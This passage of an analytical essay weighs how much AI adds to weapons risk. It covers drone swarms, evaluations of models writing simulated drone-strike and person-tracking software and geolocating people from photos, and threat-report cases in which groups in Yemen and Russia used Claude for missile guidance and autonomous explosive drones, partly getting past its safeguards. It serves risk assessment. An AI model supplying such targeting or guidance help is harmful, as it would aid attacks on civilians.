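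The Strategist expresses more concern about autonomy. It argues that terrorist attacks have usually involved a single drone because secretive networks find it hard to coordinate several pilots, and that software removes this difficulty. Software also reduces the number of accomplices who might lose their nerve or go to the police. This is a good argument, because informers and arrests have ended many plots, but it applies only to the work that software takes over, and someone still has to acquire the drones and whatever they carry.

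The same article warns that the threat from explosives and from chemical and biological agents "must not be overstated", since Australia controls them tightly. It accepts that drones could in theory disperse such agents if an attacker could obtain them. Paterson and Khalil say that Aum explored using a remote-controlled helicopter to deliver its chemical and biological weapons. But better delivery could have helped only the chemical programme, because the biological programme had no working agent.

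### Could drones become weapons of mass destruction?

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in a July essay for the magazine AI Frontiers that drones themselves should be treated as weapons of mass destruction, even without chemical or biological agents. On a battlefield, an autonomous drone has to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Software still does this badly, which is a large part of why armies keep human pilots. An attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately does not need these abilities. Choussat concludes that the technology for such an attack exists or very nearly does, and that the main remaining task is to combine the parts.

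Choussat's essay is right in its central point that a weapon is easier to automate if it doesn't have to distinguish between targets. The slow progress of autonomy on the battlefield is therefore a poor guide to when indiscriminate weapons will become possible. But such a weapon must also find its way through unfamiliar surroundings and work reliably in large numbers. Choussat's evidence comes largely from separate demonstrations and from expensive specialised drones, and no one has publicly shown the whole system working. The essay is also less certain about timing than its thesis suggests, since it allows that cheap mass swarms might be 5, 10 or 15 years away.

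*Scale.* If an attacker launches n drones, a share q of them reaches people, and each of those harms c people on average, the total harm is

H = n × q × c

Harm from drones grows only in proportion to their number, whereas a contagious pathogen can spread from a few initial infections. Autonomy might raise q, but it probably affects n most, because an attacker no longer needs a pilot for every drone.

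How much autonomy helps an attacker depends on what else is in short supply. As in the weakest-step model, the scarcest of pilots, aircraft and explosives limits how many armed drones an attacker can launch. A country with factories and arsenals may well run out of trained pilots first. Kostiuk and colleagues describe the need to train people early as the biggest lesson Ukraine has drawn from the war, since training can't be rushed. For a country short of pilots, autonomy removes the tightest limit. A small cell is more likely to run short of explosives or aircraft, which software can't supply.

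Choussat argues that governments cannot keep drones out of dangerous hands, because the parts are ordinary consumer goods and the drones themselves have many legitimate uses. The growth of Ukraine's drone production gives this some support. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that the country went from seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 to more than 500 making 4.5 million in 2025.

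However, that growth took a national war effort and did not make either side self-sufficient. Kostiuk and colleagues found that both Russia and Ukraine depend on China for chips, magnets, motors and batteries, and that Chinese export restrictions exposed this dependence. Controls may therefore do more to limit the production of millions of drones than to stop someone from buying a few. The scale that matters most for Choussat's argument is between those extremes, and there is little public evidence about it. The controls on explosives that The Strategist describes would still apply.

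Choussat and the Lowy Institute largely agree that drones are hard to detect in flight. Choussat notes that small drones are hard for radar to pick out, and the Lowy Institute's Paterson and Khalil add that no single kind of sensor covers every type, so a well-protected site needs several. Before a large attack, though, the attacker would have to gather drones and explosives, probably with help, which would give police more chances to notice than they have with a lone gunman. The foiled plots are some evidence that police do notice, but they were all small, and a state would not have to fear its own police.

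*Defence.* The fighting supports Choussat's claim that no country can protect everything. According to RUSI research reported by Euromaidan Press (2025), Russia can shoot down the great majority of long-range drones around the sites it chooses to defend, but it has too many sites to defend them all. A country has even more towns and public gatherings to protect. In a RUSI Journal study of Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russian military and industrial sites, Plichta found that such attacks can do the defender serious harm even when few succeed.

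These examples involve larger drones and damage to property, so they are only a partial guide to small drones used against people. They also show defenders adapting. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how Ukraine moved from expensive missiles to cheaper layers of guns, sensors and interceptor drones as electronic warfare became less effective. Choussat rightly replies that a defence has to be in place before the attack. This is hardest to achieve in a city at peace. In Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026), experts from the Council on Foreign Relations call the gap between the drone threat and the response "significant".

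Whether a drone swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction depends partly on the definition. If the test is how many people one attack can harm, a large enough swarm would qualify and a small swarm of identical drones would not. Inspectors can look for banned chemical and biological agents, but legitimate drones could differ from a weapon of mass destruction mostly in their number and purpose, which makes a ban much harder to write or enforce.

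Choussat expects such weapons to appeal most to rogue states that want a deterrent, and thinks terrorists might acquire them through smuggling or a state sponsor. The record of armed groups supports this view, since their most capable drone programmes have usually had a government's help or a territory to work from. Autonomous delivery would also add the most for a state that already has aircraft and explosives in quantity.

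## How much do general-purpose AI models help with guidance and targeting?

Engineers who can write the software that steers a weapon to its target are scarce and expensive. Paterson and Khalil consider the need for such skills an obstacle to building autonomous drones. General-purpose AI models might supply these skills, because they write code well and contain much specialist knowledge.

Research on the misuse of AI has concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) covers two abilities that matter for delivering conventional weapons: writing flight software for armed drones and finding people from scattered pieces of information. The company wanted to know whether AI is making this expertise less scarce.

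### Simulated drone strikes

In the main weapons test, a model had to write software that would fly a small simulated drone into a vehicle. Each launch began with the drone in the air and the vehicle in view. After a launch, the model saw the result, revised its software and tried again, with up to 12 launches per trial. Anthropic ran five trials in each of nine settings, or up to 540 launches per model. The easiest setting had a brightly coloured car parked in an empty field. In the hardest settings, the vehicle had camouflage, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

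Opus 5, one of Anthropic's own models, did best. It hit the parked car on 80% of launches, the car moving at road speed on 47%, and the car whose colour blended into the background on 8%. Its success rate across all nine settings was 20%. No model could consistently hit the camouflaged, evasive or decoy-surrounded vehicles. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in the test, hit the parked car on 15% of launches and succeeded on 1.6% overall.

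The 20% figure depends heavily on Anthropic's choice of settings. The parked car accounts for 48 of Opus 5's roughly 108 hits, so the average would have been much higher with more easy settings and lower with more hard ones. The 80% figure is also less precise than it looks, because its 60 launches came from only five separate attempts to write the software. Four perfect attempts and one complete failure would give the same score.

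Every launch counts towards the score, including those made with a model's first draft. The score therefore reflects both how quickly a model produces working software and how good the finished software is. An attacker could discard the early drafts, so the score probably understates what the finished software could do in the same simulation.

The 20% is not directly comparable with RUSI's estimate that 20–40% of Ukraine's FPV drones reach their targets, because the simulated drone starts close to a target that somebody has already picked out. It doesn't have to travel from a launch site or get past defences, which is where many real drones are lost.

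In one of Anthropic's two other flight tests, the software had to drop a weight close to a target. When the target was stationary, the weight landed within five metres of it on at least 83% of flights for all five models, including Kimi K3. In the hardest version, with a moving target and gusts of wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and no other model succeeded on more than 7%. The ability to hit a stationary target adds little to the danger, since armed groups already drop explosives from consumer drones under human control.

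The other test required the software to fly a route when satellite navigation might fail or give false readings. Four of the five models could fly the route without interference. With interference, Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres from its destination in every variation Anthropic tested. Opus 5 arrived within five metres on about a third of flights in the mildest case, and no model succeeded in the hardest.

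Across the three tests, the open-weight model came close to the leading models only on the simplest task. Anthropic warns against treating this as reassuring because it expects the gap to close. The forecast is reasonable, though Anthropic competes with the companies that make the open-weight models it tested.

### Finding people from photos and posts

In the first targeting test, Anthropic showed its models 6,000 pictures from social media and asked where each was taken, without letting them search the web or see location data. Mythos Preview, the best model, placed half of the pictures within 37 kilometres of where they were taken, and nearly a quarter within one kilometre.

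Anthropic had no human group to compare this with, so it used published results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of street-level images. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 kilometres, and Mythos Preview's was about a quarter of that. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look and move around in them, though being able to look around should have helped the players.

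The models that did best at locating photos were not the ones that did best at steering drones.

| Model | Hits on parked car | Hits in all nine settings | Median error on photos | Photos placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 20% | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 385 km | 16.7% |
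| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% | 384 km | 9.9% |

Kimi K3 is much closer to the leading models on locating photos than on drone strikes, at least by the share of photos it placed within one kilometre. Filters on the leading companies' products would therefore do less to limit access to this ability than to the ability to write guidance software.

An estimate that is off by 37 kilometres can narrow a search to a region but can't direct a weapon. The same is true of most results from a second test, in which models used a week of old posts to estimate where 1,697 Twitter users lived. The models' median errors ranged from 20 to 31 kilometres. For 135 of the users, or 8%, at least one model's estimate was within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something like a dormitory, a street or a named venue, and Anthropic thinks another 23 were mostly lucky guesses. The models located only 17 from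 subtler signs such as slang and local sports teams.

A patient person could have found many of the same clues, so speed is much of what AI adds here. In a third test, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, using invented messages from members of fictional protest movements. A typical case contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read it, while Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce a full assessment. Reading a thousand such cases would take one analyst more than a year of full-time work, but the model could assess them in about 183 hours, or less if several copies worked at once.

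Anthropic argues that the cost of finding people has protected them more than secrecy has. Much of the information needed to find someone is already online or for sale, but somebody has to put it together. If AI does that work cheaply, a small group could attempt searches it never had the staff for, and a state could use records its analysts never had time to read.

This ability matters less for a mass-casualty attack than the photo results might suggest, because someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has little need to know who they are. It is far more useful for surveillance or assassination, though it could contribute to deaths on a large scale if a state wanted to find thousands of particular people. Anthropic did not test whether models can pinpoint someone on a battlefield in close to real time, and leaves that to later research.

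### Drone-Bench

Most of this evidence concerns either finding people or flying drones. Drone-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs introduced in summer 2026, tests both together. An AI model has to write software that lets an ordinary commercial drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Such software has legitimate uses, including search and rescue, but also obvious potential for abuse.

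Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes how the test splits the task into five parts:

- building a map of the office from video
- working out where the drone is on the map
- flying from one room to another
- recognising the person from a photograph
- following the person as they move.

Andon Labs reproduced each part in simulation so that it could run many trials. Its staff then wrote their own solutions with the help of AI coding tools, and a model passes a part if it does at least as well as the staff's solution. The staff know AI well but are not full-time roboticists, so the baseline represents a competent effort, not the best that experts could do.

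Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched or beat the baseline on four parts of the test but reached only about half its score on mapping. When the researchers tried the model's software on a real drone, it recognised and followed a person better than the staff's own software did. But it could not get the drone from room to room, because errors in the map made it misjudge the drone's position. At one point it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it.

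The real flight failed where the simulation had predicted it would, which gives some support for testing the parts separately. This result also led Anthropic and Andon Labs to expect that a model would soon be able to do the whole task once it could make a good map.

A model passed the mapping part within weeks. Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, reported on 21 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to beat the baseline on all five parts. Under the test's assumptions, a model with those scores should be able to control a drone through the whole task. A complete flight with a real drone would be stronger evidence, since small errors can add up across several parts even when each part is good enough.

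The models were also inconsistent. In ten simulated runs, Fable 5 matched the baseline at least once on four parts, but its average run did so on only three. Across all the models, typical performance was about six months behind the best performance.

That lag matters less when someone can test the software before using it. Suppose a model writes good enough software one time in five. Someone who asks for ten versions has an 89% chance of getting at least one good one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but needs a test to identify it. A person with a simulator or a place to fly can therefore get close to the model's best performance, while someone who has to trust the first version gets its typical performance. As a result, the lag gives less protection against an organised programme than against an impulsive individual.

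Anthropic and Andon Labs acknowledge that conditions were easy. The drones flew slowly in one office with few people, and the researchers did not test them in crowds or outdoors.

### Writing the software or flying the drone

In all of these flight tests, the model writes software and the software flies the drone. A model could also control the drone directly, choosing each movement, but this works less well so far. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes researchers' surprise at how well GPT-6 Astra can direct a robot arm. But the model has to pause for seconds at a time to reason, and it is far too large to run on board a robot, so a drone under its control would depend on a data link, which an opponent could jam.

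Smaller models need less computing power, but they are less dependable. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated well in a test of direct control but often broke the task's rules or failed to finish it properly. For now, an attacker is likely to gain more from using a large model to write software than from using it to fly the drone. An attacker who does this needs the model only during development, so cutting off access on the day of an attack would not stop it.

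### A cell in Yemen and freelancers in Russia

People are already trying to use AI in this way. Anthropic's September threat report describes six cases that involve conventional weapons, in addition to the five biological ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Two of the six show most clearly what AI adds to guidance.

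The first involves a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and other missile designs. Anthropic says the cell used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. Its members ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a job, such as writing code, doing research or checking another copy's work. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

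The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. Claude may still have been useful, because the fault may have been in the rocket itself, and help diagnosing a failure is valuable to any engineering team. The cell had also built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude, so it kept some of what it had gained even after Anthropic banned its accounts.

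The Yemeni case is evidence that AI can help a group that has hardware but too few programmers. A cell with a rocket to fire has already overcome difficulties that would stop most would-be attackers. The cell also aimed to build a long-range missile, but nothing Anthropic reports suggests that it was close to doing so.

The second case is a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, who set out to build a swarm of explosive drones. They designed the drones' software to choose targets, including people, and decide when to detonate without human involvement. The team claimed to have funding from Russian state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic thinks the team had links to a regional university but was not part of the state. The team used most of its accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

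The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. That is far from a working swarm, which Kostiuk and colleagues judged impractical even for the armies fighting in Ukraine. But coordinating drones, recognising targets and steering would normally take several specialists, and AI let a few freelancers attempt all of it. If such a team succeeded, an army or a well-supplied armed group could use its software without developing it.

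Anthropic found that everyone who developed weapons in the cases it examined already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware. AI seems to have helped most by making up for a shortage of software engineers, and those best placed to benefit were people who had solved the other problems. This resembles the argument that trained scientists gain more than beginners from AI help with biology.

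The pattern may partly reflect how Anthropic chose the cases, since a beginner who had no drone and asked only a few crude questions would not have been notable enough to include. Anthropic also sees only the users of its own models whom it catches. Users of open-weight models leave no record with a developer. The two cases show that capable groups want this help, but not how many such groups there are or whether beginners could benefit too.

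### Why Anthropic calls its results a floor

The strike results come from a simulation, and Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces tests with real hardware. But it argues that its weapons results are better read as "a floor rather than a ceiling", because the models had no internet access and nobody to examine the flight data with them. Anthropic thinks a human partner could have corrected many of the weaker models' mistakes. It also cites the misuse cases as evidence that the threat does not exist only in simulation.

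The reply is convincing about the help a model would have, since a motivated group would search the web, try several models and combine their work with its own. It is less convincing about the physical world, because the simulated camera images are much simpler than real ones, which makes it easier to write software that recognises a vehicle. (Anthropic notes that some real drones have better cameras, which would make recognition easier.) Software that hits a simulated car on 80% of launches could do far worse on a cheap drone with a poorly fitted camera. These models can do at least as well in the simulation as the results show, but the results could still overstate how well the same software would work outside it.

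Fable 5's flight is a small piece of evidence on this. Its software recognised and followed people well on a real drone, so at least part of what it had learned to do in simulation carried over. But the drone was flying slowly in an office, and no one was trying to stop it.

A more serious gap is that none of these tests measures uplift. Anthropic says its own evaluations don't, because they measure what a model can do alone, and the laboratory trial with novices showed how far that can differ from what people achieve with a model's help. Drone-Bench does include people, but they had AI tools, so it compares AI working alone with people using AI.

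A comparison with people who had no AI could change the conclusion in either direction. Armies already use drones whose software takes over for the last part of a flight. If an attacker can buy or copy similar software, a model that writes a mediocre version from scratch adds little risk, but if the attacker can't easily get it, even a mediocre version might be much better than none. The answer probably differs between a group with a state sponsor and a person working alone.

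The tests also involved one drone at a time, mostly against one vehicle, so only the Russian project is relevant to whether AI could help an attacker use many drones at once. None of the tests involved releasing a chemical or biological agent, so they don't show how much AI helps with that.

Anthropic acknowledges that materials and manufacturing still limit what anyone can do with the software. But a model may help people obtain some of what they need. In the other Russian case, a buyer used Claude to look for suppliers and draft paperwork for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic considers it critical for future research to find out whether AI can help people overcome material limits as well as a shortage of engineers.

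## Which kind of help adds more risk?

Published work on AI and weapons contains three competing answers. One starts from pandemics, another from drones, and the third from the ordinary obstacles that defeat most attackers whatever software they have. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, but stating the premises of each makes it easier to see where it could be wrong.

| | Pandemic argument | Drone argument | Obstacles argument |
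|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A contagious agent can kill people far from the place of release, with no clear upper limit | Drones are cheap, easy to get and already kill large numbers of people | Most attackers fail, or never try, because of physical work, poor organisation or lack of motive |
| Premise | The difficulty of making such an agent is the main protection against it | An attacker who uses ordinary explosives has no agent to make | AI mainly supplies information |
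| Premise | AI can remove much of that difficulty | Skill in steering and targeting limits the harm, and AI can supply that skill | Information does not remove the obstacles |
| Conclusion | Help with design and production adds the most risk | Help with delivery adds the most risk | AI adds little at any step |

The pandemic argument resembles the one AI developers give. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company aimed its strictest safeguards mainly at biology, although a chatbot could help with many kinds of harm. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, unlike weapons with local effects. Cheaper equipment and synthetic DNA have also weakened an unplanned barrier that used to protect people.

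The drone argument has fewer defenders. Apart from Choussat's essay on drone swarms, the closest is *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), a Breaking Defense opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Brobst points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and concludes that the most likely result of AI misuse is a more effective conventional attack. But Brobst mentions drones only in passing, and asks developers to treat conventional weapons as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, not more important.

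Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, come closest to the obstacles argument. They spent a year collecting expert opinion for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and concluded that AI had not yet changed the basic barriers to any of these weapons.

### If AI did help in the laboratory

The weakest premise of the pandemic argument is that AI can remove much of the difficulty of making an agent. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit for novices doing lab work, and the best evidence that AI can help this much comes from written work. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.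 Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they do not test hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence.

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. AI made no visible difference, but everybody did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, though a pilot this small and basic can't support a much stronger conclusion.

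Sceptics noticed the gap between plans and laboratory work early. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies of the time and found that those on chatbots measured access to information and planning, which come early in the chain. They knew of no study that connected such help to the later steps, and they asked researchers to analyse the whole chain, including materials, skills and laboratories. Their conclusion that AI posed no immediate biological risk concerned the models of 2024 and is now mostly of historical interest. Their request is still relevant because hardly anyone has done that analysis.

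The nearest attempt is a survey by Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, who asked 77 people to estimate the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Thirty of the 77 had a record of accurate forecasts, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology. Their median answer was 0.3%.

They then considered a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, in which 25% of the people with AI completed the core tasks and only 5% of the others did. Under that assumption, the median chance of an outbreak rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the estimated risk.

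It is tempting to conclude that laboratory skill is not the bottleneck after all, since multiplying one step by five should multiply the whole by five. But the forecasts covered every outbreak that people might cause, including laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and coaching for novices would change those much less. Suppose that 0.2 points of the original 0.3% have nothing to do with novices and that the other 0.1 rises in proportion to their success. Then a fivefold gain gives

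0.2% + (5 × 0.1%) = 0.7%

which is the forecasters' figure. The same split gives 1.2% if half of the novices with AI succeed, and the forecasters' median for that case was 1.3%. So the survey is compatible with laboratory work being the whole bottleneck for novices, as long as novices account for only about a third of the risk to begin with. (Nobody in the survey necessarily reasoned this way. Medians from different people don't have to fit any single model.)

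These are opinions, and the people who gave them disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more. They had also expected 27% of the trial's AI group to finish, but only 5.2% did. When they learned the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest kept it the same.

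They also did not expect a fivefold gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those figures may be too low, because models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected. But the pandemic argument still depends on a laboratory effect that nobody has measured.

### What spread among the cartels

Drones kill people every day, so the drone argument can rest on actual rather than hypothetical harm. Its weak premise is that a lack of skill in steering and targeting holds attackers back and that AI will supply that skill.

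Drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels are a partial test of which kind of help adds more risk. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report that cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. At that pace, the 2023 total would be about a hundred times the 2020 total. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the spread so far to human skill, not AI knowledge.

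If groups learn to use drones from other people within two or three years, AI may only speed up what would have happened anyway and add little risk. But the speed of the growth also suggests that a lack of know-how had been holding groups back, in which case AI could provide it to those that have nobody to learn from. The count isn't enough to tell which is right, partly because cartels also have money and suppliers that most terrorists lack.

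It is also a count of attacks, not deaths. Kempkey and colleagues divide the harm from terrorism into how often people try, how often they succeed and how severe the result is (N, P and h in the earlier formula). They judge that AI help with planning is likely to raise the number of attempts and the rate of success. They are less confident about severity, because the physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. They warn that these judgements concern only the direction of a change, not its size. A mass-casualty attack by drone would need a large increase in severity, the factor they are least sure about.

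In the Breaking Defense article, Brobst makes a different argument for why knowledge matters, comparing similar attacks that had very different death tolls. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombing killed 5. The Islamic State's attacks in Paris killed 130, while the shooting in San Bernardino, California, killed 14. Brobst attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. He thinks better access to information made the Oklahoma City bombing deadlier.

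That is hard to believe as a claim about information alone, given the dates. The Oklahoma City bombers, who learned from military service, printed manuals and a novel, did far more harm in 1995 than the Boston bombers did in 2013 with the internet available. Training and the work of assembling a much larger weapon probably explain more of the difference than access to instructions does. The Paris attackers had the support of a large organisation. AI may well help with planning, but these cases support the obstacles argument as much as Brobst's.

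These points weaken the drone argument as it applies to small cells, because there is little evidence that software is what they lack. They don't refute it for states and well-supplied armed groups.

### Motive, and why it favours drones

Bajema and Zarka put about 150 questions to specialists in weapons and AI. Most of the core questions drew 29 to 53 answers on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It speeds up the work of people who already have expertise and resources, and does much less for those who have neither.

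The respondents expected the greatest near-term effects to be on planning, operational support and disinformation. This doesn't fit either of the other arguments well. Planning an operation belongs partly to delivery, but spreading false reports during an attack involves neither making an agent nor delivering it.

Bajema and Zarka also give a reason to expect AI to help with some steps more than others. AI learns from data, and civilian biotechnology produces a great deal of data about genes and proteins. Turning a living agent into a usable weapon has few civilian uses, so a model has little relevant data to learn from. This supports the view that AI will help more with biological design than with the later stages. By the same reasoning, AI should become good at flying drones, since navigation and object recognition have large civilian markets.

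The survey has limits as evidence. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured experts who advise governments. They describe the answers mostly with phrases such as "most respondents", which makes it hard to tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity. They also say in one place that capable states gain most, but in another they add scientists without knowledge of weapons, at least for biology. The two groups call for quite different safeguards.

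Tests of AI models leave out motive completely, though it is part of the obstacles argument. The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed widely believed that AI does not change most actors' decisions about whether to seek biological weapons, even if it lowers some barriers. Non-state groups in particular compare these weapons with conventional ones, which are much easier to get and control.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes similar caution among terrorist groups. A failed experiment can waste scarce money or expose members to the police, so most groups keep using methods that work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even very violent groups have supporters they do not want to kill, and a disease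 would infect those supporters too.

Terrorists do, however, take up technology that others have developed. Byman and Subrahmanian call them capable adopters rather than pioneers, and mention that the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) likewise finds that terrorists have favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt.

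A small commercial drone fits that description well, but a laboratory-made virus does not fit it at all. The caution of terrorist groups is therefore a good reason to doubt that they will cause a pandemic, but not that they will use drones.

This argument is also limited to organisations with something to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian make an exception for cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to protect. Aum was such a group. Such attackers are rare, and few have had Aum's money, but the pandemic argument requires only one to succeed. Survey answers about what most actors want can't rule that out.

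### AI inside Boko Haram

A study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, seems to weaken the claim that AI mainly supplies information. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both main factions had set up specialist AI units, which put commanders' questions to chatbots, passed the answers back and trained others. Foreign operatives came to the camps to teach, and some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves.

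The former members described using AI before and during attacks, and afterwards to review what had gone wrong. The last use is relevant here because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes attributes many failures to groups' inability to learn from their mistakes. A chatbot that helps commanders work out why an operation failed is helping to address poor organisation, which the obstacles argument treats as a problem AI cannot help with.

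But Boko Haram already had commanders, camps, weapons and foreign contacts who helped it pay for subscriptions. AI seems to have made an existing organisation work better, much as Bajema and Zarka's experts would predict. Fighters also still needed practice. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an interview with Juelich by the news agency AFP, one former fighter used AI to help learn a difficult motorcycle jump, but had to practise it repeatedly first.

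Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would have been impossible without it. Former members described more powerful explosives and fewer losses among their own fighters. Fewer losses help the group but do not directly mean more victims. The former members' accounts are from memory and mostly cover 2023 and 2024, when both the models and the safeguards were different.

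Some of the former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI has so far been conventional. Juelich told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that AI serves such groups as an "operational assistant", and that public debate about chemical and biological weapons overlooks this. Rebecca Hersman, a co-author of RAND's research agenda on these weapons, had reached the same view in separate research. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describes Boko Haram as just the start.

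Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, not to produce a wave of sophisticated attacks. Broekaert and Clarke, who study the Islamic State's use of AI, take a similar middle position. They think anything that makes an attack easier to plan is especially useful to scattered groups and lone followers, but that predictions of pandemonium will turn out to be wrong.

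The obstacles argument is therefore a good reason to avoid overestimating how much AI helps attackers, but it doesn't show that AI adds little risk. Small gains matter when a group attacks often. If a group kills 1,000 people a year and AI makes it 10% more effective, another 100 people die each year, even without a new kind of weapon.

### Expected deaths and the worst case

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what people mean by "more risk". Someone who counts expected deaths and someone who worries about the largest possible event can accept the same evidence but rank the dangers differently.

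In the forecasters' hypothetical, the chance of a major outbreak rises by 0.4 percentage points. That would add 400 expected deaths a year if such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, and 40,000 if it killed ten million. By comparison, if terrorists killed 5,000 people a year with conventional weapons and AI raised that by 10%, it would add 500 deaths a year. Brobst says only that terrorists kill thousands with these weapons, and the 10% is invented.

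| Assumption | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Conventional attacks become 10% deadlier | 500 |
| Outbreak chance up 0.4 points, 100,000 deaths | 400 |
| Outbreak chance up 0.4 points, 10 million deaths | 40,000 |

The pandemic argument is much the stronger if outbreaks tend to be very large, but has no advantage if they tend to be just over the survey's threshold. It therefore depends heavily on its first premise, that the number of deaths has no clear upper limit. That premise is sound for the worst natural pandemics, but a pathogen that somebody made in secret and could not test among people might spread poorly or not at all. If the extra chance of an outbreak were 0.4% a year, there would be about a 96% chance of ten years passing without the added outbreak. A government that ranked threats by recent deaths would put conventional attacks first for all of that time, even though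 the pandemic risk might be greater.

The conventional figure is also a total across many attacks, most of them small and most without drones, so it is stronger evidence for taking conventional weapons seriously than for the drone argument.

### Why the test results can't go on one scale

Comparing test scores doesn't settle which kind of help adds more risk. In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, a lower share than without AI. Anthropic's best model hit its target on 20% of simulated launches, but there is no result without AI to compare that with.

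The added risk from AI for any type of attack is

R = N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀

where N, P and h are again attempts, success rate and harm per success, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without AI. The laboratory trial compares people with and without AI on one part of P, which is the chance of completing some of the production work. The drone simulations estimate a different part of P, hitting a target that is already in view, and only with AI.

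Neither test measures N or h, the values on which the two types of attack differ most. A novice in the trial had eight weeks to complete the tasks, while a simulated launch takes moments and costs almost nothing to repeat. Someone who finishes a harmless stand-in still has most of the work of a biological attack left to do, but the real attack might start an epidemic. Hitting a car with one drone is close to the last step of an attack, but the harm doesn't spread any further.

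Researchers also chose how hard each test was, so a percentage from one has no natural equivalent in the other. Comparing them would require converting each score into expected harm. Parry and colleagues provide a rough conversion for the laboratory trial, based on forecasters' judgement, but the drone tests come with none. The forecasters thought the trial was a better guide to whether novices could rebuild an influenza virus than to whether an outbreak would follow.

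### How good is the evidence?

The table rates how well public evidence shows what AI adds, in either direction, not how dangerous a weapon is or how likely it is to work. "Moderate" means that people have used AI for realistic physical work and someone compared the results with work done without it. "Weak" means tests of models alone, very small trials, or individual cases. "Very weak" means there is little evidence beyond general judgement.

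| Type of weapon | Novices and small cells | Organised armed groups | Trained scientists and states |
|---|---|---|---|
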